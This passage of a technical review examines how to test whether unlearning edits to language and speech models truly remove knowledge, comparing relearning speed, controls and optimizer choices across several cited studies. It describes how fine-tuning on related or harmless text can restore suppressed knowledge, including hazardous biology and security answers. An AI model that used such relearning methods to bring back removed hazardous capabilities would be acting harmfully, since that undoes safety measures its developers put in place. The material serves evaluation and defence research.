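On CelebA, the ratios imply gains of about 70 images for the retrained model and 93 to 107 for the edited ones. That gap is too large to be explained by random variation in the generated images. But each entry comes from a single run, so the test does not measure how much retrained models differ from one another. It also measures how much each model relearns after a fixed number of steps. If the models' relearning curves cross, this can rank them differently than the time they take to reach a threshold.

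The relearning test found a difference that a loss-based membership attack on the same portraits did not. The attack scored an AUC of about 0.5 against every model, including the original, so its score can't be used to judge the edits.

### Invented authors

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) make a stronger comparison in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They edited models that had learned about TOFU's invented authors, then trained each one further on the retain set, the forget set or both. They gave the same further training to a reference model fine-tuned only on the retain set.

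The table shows extraction strength for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over TOFU's three forget sets. Higher scores mean more knowledge of the forgotten answers. RMU pushes the model's internal activity on forgotten text towards a random direction. FRP, the paper's own edit, deletes weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set.

| Model | Before | After retain set | After forget set | After both |
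|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| FRP | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.104 |

The further training was too brief to teach the reference much, even when it included the forgotten answers. The edited models gained far more from the same training, so most of what they gained must already have been in their weights. The reference never came close to the edited models' final scores, so the tester cannot calculate savings from these figures. The tester can conclude only that the reference would need more training than it received to reach those scores.

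The most striking case is RMU on the three-billion-parameter model. Before further training, the edited model scored 0.054 for extraction strength and 0.664 for utility, almost the same as the reference's 0.064 and 0.658. After training on both sets, the edited model had an extraction strength of 0.755, compared with 0.082 for the reference.

FRP came closest to the reference after further training, but did not match it in other respects. In the strongest version, shown in the table, the one-billion-parameter model's utility was 0.384 after the edit and recovered only to 0.463, compared with about 0.60 for the reference. The table gives no spread between seeds, so the difference between FRP's score of 0.104 and the reference's 0.071 could be due to chance. The gaps for gradient ascent and RMU are so much larger that seed variation is unlikely to explain them.

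### A forgotten language

The most careful measurement of savings concerns ordinary forgetting rather than an edit. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) investigates why people adopted from abroad as children relearn the sounds of a birth language they no longer understand. The study simulated adoption by training one group of speech-recognition models on German for 8,400 updates, then switching them abruptly to French.

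Within 4,000 updates of training on French, the models had lost their ability to transcribe German, by the usual measure. They correctly predicted the next piece of a German transcript 25.9% of the time, and scrambling the audio lowered this only to 25.4%. By the end of training, they were about as accurate in French as models trained only on French (93.6% versus 93.7%).

Plantinga and colleagues then trained both groups on German. The models that had once learned it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only models, with a 95% interval of 12.3% to 16.2%. The researchers computed the interval by resampling the models, and they trained at least three seeds for each condition. Resampling so few models tends to make intervals too narrow, but a somewhat wider interval would still exclude zero.

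The result is relevant to unlearning because many edits fine-tune the original model on the retain set, much as the French training overwrote German. A falling learning rate could have preserved traces of German by making later updates too small to erase them, but Plantinga and colleagues kept the rate constant after an initial warm-up and the traces still remained.

They also located the useful traces by exchanging groups of layers between German-first and French-only models, briefly adapting the joined layers on French, and repeating the German training. Exchanging the lowest layers, which process basic features of sound, reduced the German-first models' advantage the most.

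### Stored knowledge, shared features or repair

A model can relearn quickly without having stored the removed material. It may have learned features from other data that also help with this material. It may also have lost general abilities during the edit. Further training would then repair those abilities and raise its scores on everything, including the forget set.

The speech experiment shows how shared features can speed up learning. After the switch, the German-first models reached 80% accuracy in French in 30% fewer updates than models that learned French from scratch. They had not been trained on French before, so their head start came from having already learned how to process speech. A tester who compared an edited model's relearning with an untrained network's first learning could mistake such a head start for memory of the removed material, so the control needs to be a fully trained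 model that lacks only that material.

Plantinga and colleagues added a second control, models trained on English and then French, to find out how much of the savings came from German in particular. The German-first models relearned German in 12.8% fewer steps than the English-first models took to learn it, with an interval of 10.9% to 14.8%. Together, the two results imply that early English saved only about 1.7% of the steps needed to learn German, so most of the advantage came from earlier training on German.

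Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) show repair in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. They edited an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to remove hazardous knowledge, then gave the edited models a small, fixed amount of further training on part of the forget set. They also tested the models on related but harmless subjects, such as college biology and computer security, which the edit was supposed to preserve. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores about 25%.

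| Questions | Original | After RMU | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten, biology | 69.8% | 32.9% | 69.4% |
| Related, biology | 77.5% | 60.0% | 77.5% |
| Forgotten, security | 44.2% | 25.9% | 44.1% |
| Related, security | 75.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |

RMU had also damaged the related subjects, and the further training restored their scores to exactly the original level. These scores move in steps of 2.5 and 5 points, which suggests the tests had only 40 and 20 questions, so the exact match is partly luck. But the pattern is clear enough to show that the training undid broad damage rather than only reteaching the forgotten material.

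This makes the recovery on the forgotten questions harder to interpret. A model that had never read the hazardous text might still answer many of them from general biology. Suppose such a model scored 50% before the same further training and 53% after it. The edited model's rise from 33% to 53% could then come from repair and new learning, and only the remaining 16 points would be evidence of stored knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou had no model trained without the hazardous text, so they could not divide the recovery this way.

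Severe damage can produce the opposite error, making a model look strongly resistant to relearning when it can hardly answer questions about anything. The gradient-ascent version of the same model scored about 25% on the forgotten biology questions both before and after further training, but its accuracy on general subjects had fallen from 65.7% to 26.8% and recovered only to 28.7%.

### Controls that separate the explanations

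One useful control is to train the models on the retain set alone. TOFU's retain set contains nothing about the forgotten authors, so a model cannot learn their details from it. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, this training repaired the gradient-ascent model's utility, raising it from 0.199 to 0.598. It also raised that model's extraction strength on the forgotten answers from 0.086 to 0.284, while the reference model's stayed at 0.063. The repair explains why the answers became accessible again, but the model must still have stored them.

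The developer can control for damage directly by applying the same edit, with the same forget set, to a model retrained without that set, then giving both edited models the same relearning training. Sekhari and colleagues use a similar reference, but with an empty forget set. If the edited retrained model recovers as quickly as the edited original, the recovery is not evidence of stored knowledge. If the edited original recovers faster, something it learned from the forget set is helping it recover.

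A tester needs an ordinary retrained model to judge whether the edited model matches, and an edited retrained model to explain a mismatch. The ordinary one is necessary because a comparison between two edited models would not reveal an edit that damages every model in the same way.

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger devised another test, which keeps the relearning data from supplying the answers. It divides the facts to be removed into two parts that share as little information as possible. The developer edits the model to remove all the facts, and the tester then retrains it on one part and asks about the other.

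Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used this design with 80% of the facts for retraining and 20% for testing. An edit called MLP Breaking had lowered accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 27.3%. After retraining on the 80%, accuracy on the other 20% was 55.8%. The retraining did not contain those facts, so most of the recovery must have come from knowledge already in the model.

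The design still needs a control, because retraining on some facts can repair damage, teach a model the format of the questions and help it guess. For example, a model retrained on the dates of some historical events may make better guesses about other dates. Retraining a model that never learned the held-back facts would show how much accuracy can rise in this way.

For facts learned in pretraining, that control is a model pretrained on data filtered to exclude every document about the removed material. If the filter misses some documents, the control will also have learned some of the material, and the measured savings will be too small. If the filter removes too much neighbouring text, the control will lack background that a properly retrained model would have, and the savings will be too large.

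Each seed of this control requires a full pretraining run, so few experiments include it. Mandal and Gottwald reported no relearning results for their largest image model because training a control from scratch was too expensive.

### Relearning from harmless text

A model can recover forgotten facts after training on text that does not contain them, which researchers call *benign relearning*. On BLUR, an earlier benchmark, recovery was strongest when the new text was on the same topic as the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong et al., 2026) argues that similar sentence structure is a more important cause.

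Yoon and colleagues found a flaw in BLUR's comparison. BLUR trained the model for one pass through each set of texts, so larger sets gave it more updates. When they trained on every set for the same number of steps, texts on related topics lost most of their advantage. In a test about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text brought back about as much as descriptions of the characters.

Yoon and colleagues also used the best score from any training step, because recovery rose and fell during training. This avoids missing a brief peak, but the maximum of several noisy scores is higher on average than any one of them. The control must therefore be scored the same number of times.

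To separate topic from structure, they edited a model to forget ten of TOFU's invented authors and tested whether it could give their full names. One training set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another asked for the full names of different authors, with questions worded like the forgotten ones.

They measured similarity of structure by the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other:

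similarity = 1 − (number of changes) / (length of the longer text).

"Cat" and "cart" differ by one inserted letter, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. The questions about other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the forgotten questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the same authors brought back none of the names, even though the questions often contained them. Training on similarly worded questions about other authors brought the names back within a few steps. A tester who used only the first set would have concluded that the edit resisted relearning.

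This probably happened because the edit had suppressed the wrong part of the answer. Every answer began with nearly the same phrase, similar to "the full name of the author is", before giving the name. Yoon and colleagues measured the loss on both parts and found that gradient ascent suppressed the shared phrase more than the names. Training on other authors restored the phrase, and the model then produced the forgotten name.

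Even without a retrained control, this is good evidence that the names had remained in the weights. The authors are invented, so a retrained model would have had no names to recover, and the test accepted only exact full names. It is weaker evidence of how much of the forget set remained, because the experiment tested only one kind of question.

Most of the effect disappeared when the forgotten questions were reworded in many ways before the edit. The edit then suppressed phrases and names about equally, and no names returned after 50 steps. Rewording also reduced the damage to the model's other knowledge, raising its average score on the retain set from 0.16 to 0.31. These results show greater resistance to one kind of relearning, but to count as a match, the edited model would also have to respond as a retrained one does to further training on the names themselves.

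### How training choices change the verdict

The choice of training data can decide whether a test finds anything. On the three-billion-parameter model, RMU's extraction strength rose from 0.054 to 0.123 after training on the retain set and to 0.139 after training on the forget set, but to 0.755 after training on both. Part of the reason, according to Chen and colleagues, is that a weight's gradient is proportional to the activity of its input, so training hardly changes weights whose inputs are inactive on the training data. If an edit changes only weights that are active on the forget set, training on the retain set will leave most of the edit in place.

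The length of training matters too. Xiao and colleagues studied the directions in which a model's internal activity varies. Existing edits mostly changed the few directions with the most variation, and relearning reversed those changes first. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the edit that relearning reverses along a direction with variance σ² after T steps is about

1 − e^(−cσ²T),

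where c is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. When relearning has reversed 95% of the edit along the first, it has reversed only about 3% along the second.

Xiao and colleagues used this finding to design edits that act mainly on the directions with little variation. When they combined their method with another technique, accuracy on the held-back security facts rose only from 25.9% to 31.6% after retraining on the rest. A short relearning test may favour such an edit because the test mostly detects changes along other directions. Training until the retrained control reaches the threshold gives a fairer comparison but takes longer.

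The optimizer can change the size of the savings even for the same models and data. In the two-weight example, plain gradient descent took 6 steps for the edited model and 31 for the retrained one, so savings were 81%. If the optimizer instead moves each weight with a nonzero gradient by a fixed 0.1 in the direction that lowers the loss, the edited model takes 4 steps and the retrained one 8, so savings fall to 50%. This rule is a simplified version of Adam, a common optimizer that largely corrects for differences in gradient size.

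LoRA trains only a few parameters, leaving the original weights fixed and training small matrices added to them. Yoon and colleagues found that it restored forgotten answers faster and more fully than training all the weights. A developer who tests only full training could therefore miss a weakness that someone using LoRA would find.

The learning rate affects how precisely a tester can measure savings. If it is so high that both kinds of model pass the threshold before the first measurement, savings appear to be zero. If it is too low, neither may reach the threshold within the budget. The speech study measured accuracy every 100 steps and estimated when, between measurements, it crossed the threshold, which was more precise than counting epochs would have been.

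If edited and retrained weights have the same distribution, their relearning curves must match under every optimizer, learning rate and dataset. A clear difference under any one setting refutes the claim that the distributions are the same, as long as the tester chose the settings in advance or corrected for trying several. With five settings, for example, a significance threshold of 0.01 for each keeps the overall false positive rate at or below 5%. Curves that match under one setting may still differ under another.

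Chen and colleagues propose a score, FRAG, that predicts resistance to relearning without any further training. It measures how closely the edit's weight changes line up with the weights important to the forget set, then subtracts the same measure for the retain set. Across 30 edited models, FRAG had a rank correlation of −0.78 with how much forgotten material the models regained, compared with −0.36 for the total distance the weights had moved. Distance is a poor predictor partly because random damage also moves weights a long way. But FRAG compares an edited model with the original, not with a retrained one, so a high score cannot show that the edited model matches a retrained one.

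### Choosing harmless material

A relearning test can use harmless material, so a tester can study an editing procedure without restoring a model's ability to do harm. TOFU uses invented authors, Deeb and Roger's datasets include the dates of twentieth-century events, and Singh and colleagues assembled a set of little-known facts.

Controls are easiest to build for invented facts, but a model usually learns these in a short round of fine-tuning, and they may be easier to remove than facts that appeared many times in pretraining. Ataee and Triantafillou found that most edits on TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts, barely changed the model's internal sensitivity to the text, while many edits aimed at hazardous knowledge changed it substantially. Little-known real facts are closer to the practical problem, but their control is a model pretrained without them. As a compromise, the tester can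 add invented facts to the pretraining data of a small model and train another small model without them. This provides an exact control for knowledge acquired in pretraining, and the tester can train enough seeds of both models to measure how much relearning speed normally varies.
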